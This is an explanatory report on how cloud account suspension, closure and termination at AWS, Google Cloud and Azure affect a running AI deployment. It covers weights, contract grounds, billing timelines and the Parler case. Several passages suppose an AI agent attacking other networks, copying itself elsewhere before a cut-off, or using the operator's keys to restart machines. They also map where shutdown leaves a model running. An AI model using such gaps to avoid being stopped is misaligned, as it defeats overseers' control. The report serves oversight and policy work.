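# What cloud account termination removes from a running AI deployment

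## The parts of a deployed AI system and what a cloud account controls

Many organizations that run large AI models rent computers from a provider, the company that owns the machines. The best-known providers are Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud. The operator is the provider's customer, who runs the AI system. The operator holds an account through which the provider supplies machines and storage and bills for them. A cut-off is any act by which the provider takes away the use of that account, for instance over an unpaid bill, a breach of its rules or a government order.

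The effect of a cut-off on an AI system depends on where the system's parts are. Some disappear when a machine loses power, others stay in storage until someone deletes them, and a few may never have been with the provider.

### The parts and where they sit

A typical service has the following parts.

| Part | Where it sits | When the rented machine stops |
|---|---|---|
| Running program and the weights in use | GPU memory and the host's ordinary memory | Lost |
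| Weights file | Storage bucket or network disk | Remains |
| Disks and snapshots | The provider's storage systems | Remain, except disks built into the host |
| Control plane | The provider's own software, outside the rented machine | Unaffected |
| Access keys | The account, and wherever people and programs keep copies | Remain |
| Network addresses | The provider's network | Temporary ones go, reserved ones stay |
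| Logs | The provider's logging service or a storage bucket | Remain |
| An agent's memory | Usually a database, file or bucket | Remains if saved to storage |

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone with the weights file and suitable hardware can run the model. Before the model can answer anything, a machine has to copy the file into the memory of its GPUs, the chips that do the arithmetic. *FlashBoot* (2026), a paper on speeding up this step, notes that serving cannot begin until the last byte has arrived. A service loads its weights again when it adds a copy to meet demand, restarts after idling or replaces a failed machine. *LLMs in Cloud* (2026), a review, ranks the resulting delay as the most studied problem for services that start machines only on request. An operator can reload a model after its GPU memory is cleared, as long as a stored copy of the weights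 remains. If someone deletes every stored copy, the running model lasts only until its next restart, unless the operator first writes the weights from memory to disk.

GPU memory also holds a working record of the conversations in progress, called the KV cache. *Tangram* (2025) notes that serving software typically reserves the maximum space for this record in advance, so a model takes up much more memory than its weights alone.

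The host's ordinary memory may hold another copy of the weights. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) timed repeated starts of a 16.38 GB model from a shared network file system and from local storage. These took 11.07 and 10.90 seconds respectively, a difference within the noise, because the operating system had kept the weights in memory after the first load and read them from there. Ending the AI program but leaving the machine on therefore probably doesn't clear the weights from the machine. The GPU may also keep them. *Tangram* proposes leaving weights in GPU memory after a model shuts down, so that the next start can skip the transfer.

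According to AWS's *How EC2 instance stop and start works*, stopping a whole instance (a rented virtual machine) erases its memory and any data on its "instance store" (disks built into the host computer), and releases the public address that AWS assigned to it automatically. Its network disks keep their data. When the operator starts the instance again, it usually runs on a different physical computer with those disks reattached. A snapshot, which is a stored copy of a disk at one moment, exists separately from the disk, so the operator can rebuild a machine from it even after the disk is gone.

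The control plane is the software that starts, stops and directs machines. AWS's *Control planes and data planes* explains that to launch an instance, the control plane has to find a physical host with room, allocate a network interface, prepare a disk and generate credentials. The running instance belongs to what AWS calls the data plane, as does reading from a disk or a storage bucket. AWS's *Static stability* describes how the data plane is designed to keep its existing state and go on working when the control plane is unavailable. This protects customers during outages, but it also means that locking an operator out of the control plane does not by itself halt a model that is already running. The model can keep running until the provider stops the machines too.

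Access keys are the credentials that people and programs use to access the account. AWS distinguishes the account from its users, who hold the credentials. An operator may have many users, including software that signs in without a person present. After a cut-off, these keys no longer work on the account, though their holders still have them. The cut-off does not affect keys to other companies' services, which an AI agent may well have on the same disk.

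Users need a network address to reach the service, and they mostly find it through a domain name. The name may be registered with a company other than the cloud provider, in which case the operator can point it at machines elsewhere after the provider cuts off the account. If AWS handles the registration, it sends daily emails for up to five days after an account closes and then suspends the domain.

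CloudTrail, the AWS service that records actions in an account, can keep delivering events after the account closes unless the customer deleted the trails beforehand. This helps investigators, who may otherwise lose access to evidence when the account is terminated.

An agent, meaning a model that carries out tasks in steps with tools, often keeps notes between sessions, such as task lists, past conversations and facts about its users. These notes are small compared with the weights, and an operator who has them can resume the agent's work on any other copy of the same model.

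### The unit that the provider controls

Cloud providers group each customer's resources into units, and a cut-off affects those in the unit the provider acts on. On AWS, the unit is the account, which AWS describes as both a container for resources, such as instances and storage buckets, and a security boundary. By default, nothing in one account can access anything in another, even when the same customer owns both. Large customers often have many accounts and group them in an organization.

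Microsoft tells readers who know AWS that the subscription is Azure's nearest equivalent to an AWS account. Microsoft's *Describe Azure management infrastructure* defines a subscription as a unit of management, billing and scale. In Microsoft's terms, an Azure account is an identity that can have several subscriptions. An instruction to "close the Azure account" is therefore ambiguous, and whoever gives it should list the subscriptions it covers.

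Google Cloud's *About resource hierarchy* describes the project as the unit that holds virtual machines and storage buckets. Projects can sit in folders beneath an organization. A separate billing account pays for these resources. According to Google Cloud's *Guide to Cloud Billing Resource Organization and Access Management*, one billing account can pay for several projects, and a project without one cannot use Google Cloud services.

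What stops running depends on whether the provider acts against a user's account, a project or a billing account. According to Google Cloud, if it disables the account of one project owner, the project keeps running as long as it has another active owner. If it suspends the project, the project's workloads stop. Suspending the billing account suspends the resources of every project attached to it, including any unrelated to the AI system.

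### Suspension, closure, termination and deletion

Suspension is a reversible block on the account while the contract stays in force. Under its June 2026 Customer Agreement, AWS may suspend an operator immediately upon notice for reasons including a security risk, a material breach or non-payment (AWS, 2026). The suspension can cover all services or only some, and it can apply to one of the operator's own users. The operator still owes any fees AWS bills for the suspension period.

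When an AWS account is closed, the customer can usually have it reopened within 90 days, but cannot access its content until it is reopened. Closing an account serves as the customer's notice that the contract is over, which is one reason people treat closure and termination as the same thing.

Termination ends the contract. AWS can terminate for any reason with at least 30 days' notice, and the contract stays in force until the date in the notice. It can also terminate immediately to comply with the law or a government request. An operator who has received a termination notice may therefore still have a working account. Under suspension, the contract remains in force but the operator has no working machines.

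Deletion removes the stored data some time after the cut-off. The delay differs between providers, and deletion can happen without a termination. Google marks a project for deletion once it has been suspended for nine months, even if nobody has ended the contract. Microsoft's *Cancel and delete your Azure subscription* describes cancellation and deletion as separate steps. Cancellation deallocates the virtual machines and makes storage read-only, and the subscription is deleted later.

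Providers' labels can mislead someone checking whether an account has been cut off. Until September 2026, AWS showed the status "suspended" both for accounts it had blocked and for accounts customers had closed. AWS introduced a new field to tell them apart, but older records and scripts may still contain the ambiguous word. Under the new scheme, an account marked "pending closure" still works. In Microsoft's *Azure subscription states*, "disabled" can result from an expired credit as well as from a deliberate cancellation.

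"Terminate" can also mean deleting a single virtual machine, as in AWS's *How instance termination works*. This erases the machine's memory and built-in disks but does not affect the contract. Anyone who orders an AI deployment "terminated" should specify whether they mean deleting virtual machines or ending the contract.

### User access, the cloud account and the physical machine

"Switching off a model" can mean any of three things. One is ending a user's access, which happens when the company that offers the model stops answering that user's requests. The program, the weights and the cloud account can all stay as they were.

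A US government directive of June 12, 2026 led to a cut in user access, which is different from the termination of a cloud account. The directive barred foreign nationals from two of the AI company Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) announced that the company would disable both for all customers and leave its other models available. After government approval on June 26, Mythos 5 returned for a limited group, which Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, put at over 100 US companies and federal agencies. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government lifted the controls on June 30 and access to Fable 5 returned on July 1.

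The cloud provider can terminate the operator's account without the operator's cooperation, which is normally needed to cut off user access. Termination affects everything the operator keeps in that account, including services unrelated to the model.

The third part is the physical machine. Cutting the power to a computer stops whatever is running on it, but the account remains open and the control plane can start a replacement. On AWS this can happen automatically if the instance belongs to an Auto Scaling group, a set of machines that AWS keeps at a chosen size. AWS treats any instance in the group that is not running as unhealthy and replaces it. Seizing one rack of servers might therefore interrupt such a service only until the new machine loads the model's weights.

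Cutting off a cloud account leaves the hardware running. Microsoft calls a virtual machine "deallocated" when it has released its lease on the underlying hardware, which the provider can then rent to another customer. A machine listed only as "stopped", by contrast, keeps its place on the host. An inspector who finds the data center's GPUs busy can't tell from that alone whether the operator's model is still on them, but could find out from the provider's records of which account is using which machine.

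### The example deployment

An invented service makes it easier to follow what each step removes. Its operator runs a model with 200 billion parameters, the individual numbers that make up the weights. The size of a weights file is the number of parameters multiplied by the bytes that each one takes up. *Breaking the Ice* (2026) works this out for a small model: 1.8 billion parameters at 2 bytes each come to about 3.6 GB. The example model uses 8 bits, or 1 byte, per parameter:

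200 billion parameters × 1 byte = 200 GB

At 2 bytes per parameter the same model would need 400 GB.

Eight copies of the model run on 64 GPUs at one provider, under a single account. Four copies are in one region, meaning a geographic group of data centers, and four are in another. Each copy has a machine with eight GPUs and spreads its weights evenly over them:

64 GPUs ÷ 8 copies = 8 GPUs per copy

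200 GB ÷ 8 GPUs = 25 GB of weights per GPU

Suppose that each GPU has 80 GB of memory. Each copy then has 640 GB, of which the weights take 200 GB, leaving 440 GB for the KV cache and the serving software. The whole service has 5,120 GB of GPU memory, of which 1,600 GB holds the same 200 GB of weights, stored eight times.

In each region, a shared network disk holds the weights file, the serving software and the agent's notes, and the four machines there load from it. The provider snapshots both disks every night. The operator also keeps a copy of the weights on a server in its own office and a standby copy in storage at a second provider. No machine runs the standby copy until the operator needs it.

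| Copies of the weights | Place | Combined size | In the first provider's account? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight running copies | GPU memory, two regions | 1,600 GB | Yes |
| Two weights files | Network disks, one per region | 400 GB | Yes |
| Nightly snapshots | First provider's storage | 200 GB recoverable from each | Yes |
| Standby copy | Second provider's storage | 200 GB | No |
| Office copy | The operator's own server | 200 GB | No |

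If the first provider stops all 64 GPUs, the service goes down and 1,600 GB of weights are lost from GPU memory. The model remains on two disks, in every snapshot and in two places outside the account. *Inference for Reasoning Models* measured a loading speed of roughly 10 GB per second for weights already in a host's memory. At that speed, once a machine is ready, 200 GB would load in about 20 seconds, though a first read from storage would take longer. A restart does not require all 64 GPUs. Three 80 GB GPUs can hold the weights of one copy with 40 GB to spare.

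## Grounds, notice and billing disputes: choosing how to cut a customer off

A provider's contract with the operator limits when the provider can take back its machines, by listing the grounds for a cut-off and the notice the provider must give. Whoever orders a cut-off should choose the ground with care, because it affects how soon the provider can act, whether the operator can reverse the cut-off by paying a bill, and whether the operator can collect its data afterwards.

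### Powers under the AWS Customer Agreement

AWS last revised its standard contract in June 2026, though the change notes in AWS's *Customer Agreement* (2026) describe only a new contracting company for customers in Mexico. The fastest power is immediate suspension, for which section 4.1 requires AWS to determine reasonably that at least one of these grounds applies:

- The use of the service poses a security risk to AWS or any third party, could harm AWS's systems or another customer, could expose AWS or others to legal liability, or could be fraudulent.
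- The operator, or one of the operator's own users, is in material breach of the agreement.
- The operator has not paid.
- The operator has stopped trading normally or has entered bankruptcy or a similar proceeding.

The security ground fits most emergencies involving an AI system. If an agent on rented machines is breaking into another company's network, it poses a risk to a third party, and AWS can act even if its own systems are unharmed. The ground is harder to apply to a model that officials consider dangerous but has caused no trouble.

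A government request is a ground for immediate termination, though it is not listed as a ground for suspension. Section 5.2(b) covers "requests of governmental entities" as well as legal requirements, so officials could get an account terminated with a request that has no legal force. However, AWS has promised not to disclose an operator's content to a government unless the law or a binding order makes it necessary.

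AWS can also terminate immediately when it has a ground for suspension and the operator either cannot remedy the problem or has not remedied it within 30 days of the suspension. If an intruder used a stolen access key to run malware on the operator's machines, for example, the operator could remedy the problem by replacing the key. The clause gives no examples of a problem that cannot be remedied, so an operator has room to contest AWS's view that a breach is beyond remedy.

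AWS can end the contract under section 5.2(a) by giving at least 30 days' notice, even if the operator has done nothing wrong. It could suspend an operator on security grounds and send this notice the same day. The contract would then end after 30 days, whether or not AWS could show that the breach was beyond remedy.

Termination without cause has a drawback if the aim is to keep the weights from the operator. AWS promises that for 30 days afterwards it will not remove the operator's content because of the termination, and will let the operator retrieve it if they have paid everything they owe. The promise does not cover a termination under section 5.2(b).

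### How Google Cloud and Microsoft differ

If an operator breaks Google's acceptable use policy, Google Cloud asks it to correct the violation and can suspend the operator if it doesn't do so within 24 hours. But Google can suspend immediately to protect its services or other customers, to comply with the law, or because it suspects that an outsider has got into the account. It can also suspend immediately when the operator breaches the restrictions in section 3.3 of its terms, which forbid any use that violates the acceptable use policy. Read literally, this lets Google skip the 24 hours for any violation of the policy.

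Google changed its suspension section in October 2025. Google Cloud (2026) describes the change as adding Google Workspace, its office software, so the rules for rented machines probably stayed the same. In the same revision, Google removed its right to terminate the contract because the customer is insolvent.

Google has since widened its powers, according to ConductAtlas (2026), a website that tracks changes to companies' terms. Until September 2, 2026, Google had to give a customer in material breach 30 days to fix the breach before terminating. It can now terminate immediately if it reasonably determines that the breach cannot be fixed. In October, ConductAtlas recorded a further change that explicitly extended Google's use restrictions to "AI Agents".

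| Situation | AWS | Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of the acceptable use policy | Suspension upon notice, if the breach is material | Suspension after 24 hours, or immediately under section 3.3 |
| Danger to the provider's systems or other customers | Suspension upon notice | Immediate suspension |
| Late payment | Suspension upon notice | Suspension |
| Legal requirement | Immediate termination | Immediate suspension or termination |
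| Government request without legal force | Immediate termination | Not a listed ground |
| Breach beyond remedy | Immediate termination | Immediate termination since September 2026 |
| No cause | Termination after 30 days' notice | Termination after 30 days' notice |

Giving notice takes very little time. Google treats an emailed notice as received when Google sends it, even if no one has read it. The terms for Microsoft's online services allow notice by email, through the service's portal or on a website, and treat it as given on the date Microsoft makes it available. When Google Cloud suspends a project, it emails the project's owners. After an immediate suspension, it also explains the basis if the customer asks and the law allows.

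One Microsoft agreement also lets the company suspend the use of products sold on academic, government or nonprofit terms if the customer turns out not to qualify, regardless of the customer's conduct. If an operator bought its Azure subscription through a reseller, Microsoft also allows the reseller to suspend or cancel it at the customer's request or in cases of non-payment or fraud. Someone seeking a cut-off may therefore have two companies to approach.

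These are standard terms, and a large AI company may well have negotiated its own. Google's online terms do not apply to a customer that has signed an offline contract for the same account. It helps to check which contract covers the account before relying on the periods above.

### Measures short of a full cut-off

Suspending the whole account may do more harm than the problem justifies, particularly if the operator also runs a hospital's booking system on it. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) proposed that providers act as intermediaries between governments and the developers of the most advanced AI. They wrote that a provider could penalize a customer who breaks the rules by denying all access and reporting the customer to the authorities, or by turning off only the workload of concern, reducing the customer's computing power, or imposing a fine.

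The AWS agreement permits stopping one workload while leaving the operator's other services running, but the provider has to know which machines to stop. Heim and colleagues rated cutting off whole accounts as highly feasible and already widely done. They judged that providers could not yet cut off a particular model without directly observing the customer's code or data, though further technical work might change this.

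A provider can learn something about a workload from outside it, for example from power draw and network traffic. Heim and colleagues cite a classifier that identified, with 95% accuracy, which of ten model architectures an AI workload used. They doubt it would do as well in a commercial data center, because researchers generated most of the data by running the workloads themselves on a few types of hardware. Even a 5% error rate could be too high if each mistake means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator. The provider also could not tell from the architecture whose model it was.

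The difficulty is smaller when a complaint identifies the machines. If a company under attack supplies the network address that the attack came from, the provider can look up which instance was using it. But stopping that instance leaves the account working, so the operator, or an agent holding the operator's keys, can start another. Stopping a single workload therefore suits cases where the operator is cooperating.

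Reducing an operator's computing power may be appropriate while an investigation is under way, because the operator's customers keep some service and the provider can easily restore the rest. It limits how much a model can do, but not how capable the model is. If the provider cut the example deployment from 64 GPUs to eight, one copy of the model would remain, which could serve roughly an eighth of the users with answers of the same quality. Even three GPUs can hold the weights:

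64 GPUs − 3 GPUs = 61 GPUs removed

61 ÷ 64 = 95% of the hardware

A 95% reduction could therefore leave the model running, but slowly. A reduction would mainly delay training. A run planned for 90 days would take about 180 if the provider halved the number of GPUs and the work slowed in proportion.

A fine may deter a company that values its profits. It also leaves every machine running, which spares customers who had no part in the violation but does not stop ongoing harm.

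Heim and colleagues also describe holding a workload until the customer has the right approvals, much as a bank delays a suspicious transfer. A provider could refuse to supply the computing power for a large training run until the developer proves it has notified the government. The provider then doesn't have to interrupt a run in progress, but it must know about the run beforehand.

Contracts also provide for cutting off a single user of the operator's service. Under the AWS agreement, an operator who learns that one of its users has caused a violation must immediately suspend that user's access. Someone who misuses a chatbot can lose access this way while everyone else keeps it. The operator usually has to carry out the suspension, since it knows who its users are and the provider may not.

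A provider can reasonably start with the mildest measure and escalate when the operator responds to messages and the harm is slow. If an agent is spreading or attacking other systems, the provider would do better to suspend the whole account first and then restore the unrelated services one at a time. Suspension is reversible, so a mistaken one interrupts the operator's service for some hours or days, whereas a mild measure that fails could give the agent time to copy itself elsewhere.

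Heim and colleagues considered what authority a government would need to order any of this. At the time, US rules under Executive Order 14110 envisaged restrictions on foreign customers with a pattern of malicious cyber activity. The rules gave the government no explicit power to make a provider stop a foreign customer from training a model that might be misused later, and they did not cover risks from models developed in the United States. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Heim and colleagues recommended formal rules on who may use computing power at a given scale, set channels between providers and regulators, and a process for appeal and corrective action. Under the standard contracts, the provider makes the first judgment about whether a customer's conduct justifies cutting it off.

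### An unpaid bill, step by step

Non-payment is an ordinary reason for a cut-off and has the clearest timetable. AWS normally bills once a month, but it can bill more often if it reasonably suspects fraud or a risk of non-payment. If the operator's usual card fails, AWS can charge any other valid payment method on the account. Once the operator breaches its payment obligations, AWS can suspend the operator upon notice, and the agreement sets no minimum delay.

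According to the AWS help article *How do I reactivate my suspended AWS account?*, updated in March 2026, the operator has 30 days from the suspension to have the account reinstated. After that, AWS closes the account, and the closure becomes permanent 60 days later. However, AWS's account management guide, its help article *Can I reopen my closed AWS account?* and a 2024 answer on AWS re:Post, the company's question-and-answer site, all put permanent closure 90 days after the account is closed.

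The calendar below applies these periods to the example deployment, as if it were running on AWS. It assumes that the operator stops paying for use from January 1, 2027, and that AWS suspends the account on March 1.

| Date in 2027 | Days since suspension | Event |
|---|---|---|
| January 1 | | Unpaid use begins |
| Early February | | AWS bills for January and the payment fails |
| March 1 | 0 | AWS suspends the account |
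| March 31 | 30 | AWS closes the account |
| April 30 | 60 | Last day to pay in full and keep the right to reopen |
| May 30 | 90 | Permanent closure, if the period is 60 days |
| June 29 | 120 | Permanent closure, if the period is 90 days |

Permanent closure could fall on either May 30 or June 29. An operator that wants its data back should plan for the earlier date. An official waiting for AWS to start deleting the data should not assume that deletion has begun before June 29.

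An operator who has not paid faces an earlier deadline than either. AWS will reopen a closed account only if it receives the full outstanding balance within 30 days of the closure, in this case by April 30. After that, AWS may keep the data for another month or two, but the operator can no longer recover it by reopening the account.

In the first 30 days, the operator can restore everything quickly. If it pays all past charges with a credit card, AWS reactivates its services automatically, usually within a few minutes, though it can take up to 24 hours. With other payment methods, the operator has to contact AWS support. If AWS suspended the account for another reason, the operator may have to supply information and wait for AWS to review it.

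While an AWS account is suspended, the operator cannot delete anything in it, and AWS support cannot do so on the operator's behalf. This may help investigators, because the operator can't destroy evidence through the account.

Azure cuts customers off more gradually. According to Microsoft, a subscription with an unpaid bill first becomes "past due". Every operation remains available, so the operator can keep running its model and rent more GPUs. If the operator still does not pay, the subscription may become "warned". Its resources then go offline, and Microsoft stops charging for the subscription. The operator cannot create new resources but can recover existing ones once the subscription is active again. The next state is "disabled", which lasts 1 to 90 days depending on the type of subscription and ends in permanent deletion. Unlike on AWS, an operator can still delete its resources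 while the subscription is warned or disabled.

Google may close a Cloud billing account for non-payment, which stops the billable services in every project attached to it. Google Cloud's *Reopen a closed Cloud Billing account* explains that paying does not necessarily restore all of them. The operator may have to restart its virtual machines by hand and cannot restart any that use disks built into the host. Clusters run by Google's container service can take up to an hour to recover.

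### What the operator owes

Suspension does not cancel the operator's debts. Suppose that the example operator pays $2 per GPU per hour, a price chosen to make the arithmetic simple:

64 GPUs × 24 hours × $2 = $3,072 a day

From January 1 to March 1 is 59 days:

59 days × $3,072 = $181,248

AWS can add interest of 1.5% a month on late payments, or about $2,700 a month on this sum. The agreement lets AWS choose not to bill for the suspension period unless it reinstates the account, so an operator who returns may face charges that it would otherwise have avoided. A suspension does not entitle the operator to service credits, which are discounts AWS gives customers when a service falls short of its promised availability.

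An operator that thinks AWS was wrong to suspend it can't deduct its losses from the bill. The agreement requires payment "without setoff or counterclaim", so the operator has to pay the full $181,248 and pursue its claim separately. That claim may not be worth much, because the agreement excludes liability for lost profits and for services being unavailable, and limits most other claims to what the operator paid for the services concerned over the previous 12 months.

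Prepaid or reserved capacity adds to the cost. AWS offers lower prices to customers who commit to a certain amount of use, under arrangements called Reserved Instances and Savings Plans. It goes on sending invoices for these after an account closes, until the commitment expires. If the example operator had committed to all 64 GPUs until the end of the year at the same price, then between the closure on March 31 and the last possible date for permanent closure on June 29 it would owe:

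90 days × $3,072 = $276,480

It could not use the machines in that time. The University of Iowa warns its staff that closing an AWS account forfeits the unused part of any reserved term, and that if someone reopens the account, AWS will charge retrospectively for resources left in it. On Azure, billing stops as soon as the customer cancels a subscription, apart from a final invoice for earlier use, and Microsoft does not charge for the data it keeps after cancellation.

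After a termination without cause, AWS lets the operator retrieve its content only if it has paid everything due under the agreement. When a Google Cloud contract ends, the customer normally loses access to its data, and all fees are due when the final bill arrives. These rules put pressure on an operator whose only copy of the weights is with the provider, but they have little effect on the example operator, which has another copy in its office.

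### Disputed bills and emergencies

Disputing a bill may delay a cut-off on Google Cloud. Late payment entitles Google to suspend the service, but Google does not count an amount as late if the operator disputed it in good faith before the payment was due. If Google accepts that it made a mistake, it issues a credit and the operator pays the rest.

Since September 2026 this protection has been weaker for customers who use payment methods without immediate authorization, such as bank transfers. According to ConductAtlas, Google can now suspend them before they miss a payment if it reasonably determines that there is a risk of non-payment.

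The payment and suspension clauses in the AWS agreement contain no exception for disputed bills. AWS may well hold off on suspending an account while its staff look into a complaint, but the operator has no right to insist on it. With any provider, a billing dispute does not prevent a suspension on other grounds, such as security.

Someone who wants to stop a dangerous AI system may be tempted to use an unpaid bill as the reason, since it avoids an argument about whether the system is dangerous. It is a poor choice in an emergency. If the operator has paid, the provider has no such ground at all, and if one card has failed, AWS may collect the money from another. In the calendar above, the operator had 59 days of unpaid use before the suspension:

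64 GPUs × 24 hours × 59 days = 90,624 GPU-hours

On Azure, the model could keep running throughout the past-due period. More importantly, the operator can end a billing suspension by paying. A company with a working credit card could restore its AWS services within minutes, whatever the model had been doing. Paying the bill does not lift a suspension for a security risk, so the provider should name that risk in its notice and handle any debt separately.

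### Parler v. Amazon

Parler, a social network popular with supporters of President Trump, ran on AWS. On January 9, 2021, three days after the attack on the US Capitol, AWS told Parler by email that it would suspend the company's account at 11:59 p.m. Pacific time the next day. In the email, which BuzzFeed News published, AWS wrote that over several weeks it had alerted Parler to 98 posts that encouraged violence, and that Parler had no effective way of removing such posts. AWS offered to preserve Parler's data so the company could move it to other servers.

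Parler thus had little more than a day's notice. The site went offline that night, and on January 11 Parler sued in the federal court in Seattle and asked for an order restoring its service. It argued that AWS should have given it 30 days to remedy any breach. It also accused AWS of violating antitrust law by conspiring with Twitter, a competitor of Parler, and of interfering with Parler's business.

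Judge Barbara Rothstein refused a preliminary injunction on January 21, finding that Parler was unlikely to succeed on its claims. The contract allowed AWS to suspend or terminate immediately upon notice, and Parler had not denied that it was in breach when AWS acted. She noted Parler's admission that money could make up for much of the harm, and rejected the idea that the public interest favored forcing AWS to host violent content.

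Parler came back online on February 15 after five weeks down. NPR identified its new host as SkySilk, a small company near Los Angeles. In March, Parler dropped the federal case and sued AWS in Washington state court.

AWS had given notice and shut Parler down before Parler sued, and the court ruled 11 days after the deadline in AWS's email. A provider that acts on a clear contractual ground can therefore expect to finish a suspension before a judge considers it. Parler's case was weak, though, because Parler did not deny the breach. An operator with evidence that it broke no rules might persuade a judge to issue a temporary order within days, and the provider would then have to restore an account it had already suspended.

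In 2021, AWS's contract let it terminate immediately whenever it had the right to suspend. The current agreement also requires that the problem cannot be remedied or has gone unremedied for 30 days. An operator in Parler's position today would have a better argument against immediate termination, but AWS could still suspend its account just as fast. In an emergency, the provider is safer suspending the account and leaving termination for later.

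Parler took five weeks to come back online, partly because many companies were unwilling to do business with it. An AI operator may have less trouble. The example operator already stores a copy of its weights with a second provider, and would need only enough GPUs there to run one copy of the model.

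## Whether computation stops at once

An operator can lose the right to use its machines the moment the provider gives notice of a cut-off, but the machines may keep running for minutes or hours afterwards. Microsoft and Google state in their documentation that they shut down the machines of customers they cut off. AWS states only that the customer loses access. None of the three promises a time by which every machine will have stopped.

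| Act | Effect on a running machine | Published timing |
|---|---|---|
| AWS suspends an account | Operator loses access; current documents leave open whether the machine stops | None |
| AWS closes an account | Operator loses access to all services | Can take several hours across regions and services |
| Microsoft disables an Azure subscription | Deallocated | None for the machine itself |
| Google suspends a project or billing account | Shut down | None |
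| A reseller suspends a Google customer's sub-billing account | Keeps running | Not applicable |

### AWS

The AWS agreement allows the company to suspend a customer's "right to access or use" its services but doesn't cover what happens to the machines. AWS's list of account states describes a suspended account as unusable because AWS has restricted access, although the account holder can still view bills and contact support. The AWS help article on suspended accounts doesn't mention running instances either.

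An older answer on AWS re:Post is more specific. A customer asked whether AWS still charges for a suspended account, and someone signing as David C replied on the company's behalf. According to the reply, any command the customer sent would fail, and the customer could not access its running instances. But AWS would not immediately delete the customer's data or terminate the instances, and charges would continue.

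AWS's *Amazon EC2 instance state changes* explains that terminating an instance deletes it, while a stopped instance can be started again at any time. AWS could therefore stop every instance in a suspended account and still keep David C's promise not to terminate them. The rest of David C's answer makes that reading less likely, because it refers to "running" instances and continuing usage charges, and AWS charges only for a stopped instance's storage.

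Customer reports differ on whether computation stops. In *Urgent* (2025), a customer who had just paid an overdue bill wrote that AWS listed all the customer's instances as running, but that the customer could not log in to, stop or start them, and that the customer's websites were down. *FOR TWO DAYS, MY ACCOUNT IS LOCKED AND EC2 IS DOWN* reports that an online voting site's instance had stopped after AWS suspended the account over a payment problem. Neither post is good evidence of a general rule. The first customer's machines might have stopped and then restarted after the payment, and AWS may treat accounts differently depending on why it suspended them.

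The current official documents neither confirm nor contradict the older answer. Anyone who asks AWS to suspend an account in an emergency should also ask it, in writing, to stop the instances, and should assume the model is still running until AWS confirms that it has stopped them.

AWS treats blocking access and stopping machines as separate steps when it advises customers on freezing their own accounts. *Suspended OU* recommends first preventing most users from sending commands to the account. The customer can then stop whatever is running there, to reduce risk and possibly save money.

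Disabling a region is an even clearer case of machines running when no one can manage them. Customers can disable some AWS regions for their own accounts. AWS's *Disable opt-in Regions for Lightsail*, which covers the company's simplified hosting service, warns that customers can then no longer manage their resources in the region, but that the resources keep running and AWS keeps charging for them. According to AWS's *disable_region*, the process takes a few minutes for most accounts but can take several hours, and it destroys the account's access permissions in that region. AWS may handle suspensions differently, but its systems can evidently remove a customer's permissions and leave the machines on.

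Closing an account is slower than suspending it. AWS warns that closure can take several hours to take effect in every region and service. The account stays usable while AWS processes the request, so the operator can keep giving commands. AWS doesn't say when during that time an instance stops.

It is also unclear whether closing an account stops everything. AWS tells customers that they don't need to delete their resources first, and that the final bill covers use up to the closure. But AWS's *How do I terminate active resources that are no longer needed*, written for customers in China, lists resources that were still running at closure as one reason for a later bill. AWS's *Understanding unexpected charges* says that customers can sign in for 90 days after closing an account and view resources "that are still active".

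AWS makes one explicit exception for GovCloud, a separate set of AWS regions for US government work. Each GovCloud account is linked to a standard account. AWS says closing the standard account does not automatically terminate what is running in GovCloud, and the GovCloud account closes within the next billing cycle. Because AWS normally bills monthly, a model there could run for several more weeks.

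If AWS stops individual machines but leaves the account open, it also has to deal with any service that restarts them. Two such services are Auto Scaling, described earlier, and Elastic Beanstalk, which runs web applications and automatically relaunches anything the customer stops. The customer has to shut down the Elastic Beanstalk environment before shutting down the machines.

### Azure

According to Microsoft's documentation, when a subscription becomes disabled, Microsoft deallocates its virtual machines, frees their temporary network addresses, makes storage read-only and disables other services. A deallocated machine no longer has hardware assigned to it, so no model can be running on it. If Microsoft later reactivates the subscription, the machines may have different addresses, in which case any program still using an old address will fail to connect.

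The operator can't restart the machines while the subscription is disabled, because Microsoft blocks all start requests. The block also applies to software that holds valid keys, so an AI agent with access to the subscription could not restart its own machine.

Microsoft doesn't publish a time limit for deallocation. It warns that a subscription's cancellation can take up to 10 minutes to appear in the portal, the website where customers manage their resources. An inspector who checks during those minutes may still see the subscription as active.

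The portal can also show conflicting statuses for the same machine. In *Is virtual machine really really deallocated?*, a customer whose subscription had been disabled, probably for exceeding a spending limit, found one machine listed as stopped but not deallocated, while the machine's own page showed it as deallocated. The customer tried to stop it again, but the attempt failed because the subscription was read-only. Less than 24 hours later, the list showed every machine as deallocated. The list was probably slow to update, and the machine had stopped computing under either status. But because the disabled subscription is read-only, even a willing operator can't deallocate a machine that Microsoft's automatic process misses.

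None of this happens while a subscription is only past due, so an official who hears that Microsoft has "taken action" over an unpaid bill should ask what state the subscription is in.

### Google Cloud

Google Cloud says that when it suspends a project for breaking its terms, it shuts down the existing workloads and users lose access. The notice to the project's owners explains how they can appeal. Google doesn't publish how long the shutdown takes, but the Railway case, described below, suggests it can take less than 20 minutes.

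Google has described the deletion of a project in more detail, in a document last updated in May 2024. According to Google Cloud, the process runs as follows:

1. Google looks up the project's unique number.
2. It broadcasts a suspension signal to every Google Cloud product that holds something under that number.
3. Compute Engine, the product that rents out virtual machines, suspends operations for the project. Tables in Bigtable, a database product, enter a recovery period of up to 30 days.
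4. When the recovery period ends, Google broadcasts a second signal, which tells the products to begin deleting.
5. Google waits for the products to acknowledge, and repeats the signal if necessary.

According to Google's guide to restarting services, all the resources in a project stop when the project shuts down. "Suspends operations" therefore means more than Compute Engine refusing new commands. However, Google mentions acknowledgements only for the deletion signal. These may come a month after the suspension signal and might not reveal a machine that kept running in between.

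The order in which products respond to the first signal could affect an AI system. A model already in GPU memory doesn't need its storage bucket to answer questions. If the storage product responded first and Compute Engine some minutes later, the model would keep working in the meantime, but it couldn't save anything to the bucket or load another copy from it.

A stopped Google machine may stay off after the suspension ends, because the operator may have to restart it by hand and restore its temporary network address. This gives an official some extra time if the provider lifts a suspension too early, though an operator who is watching could restart the machines quickly.

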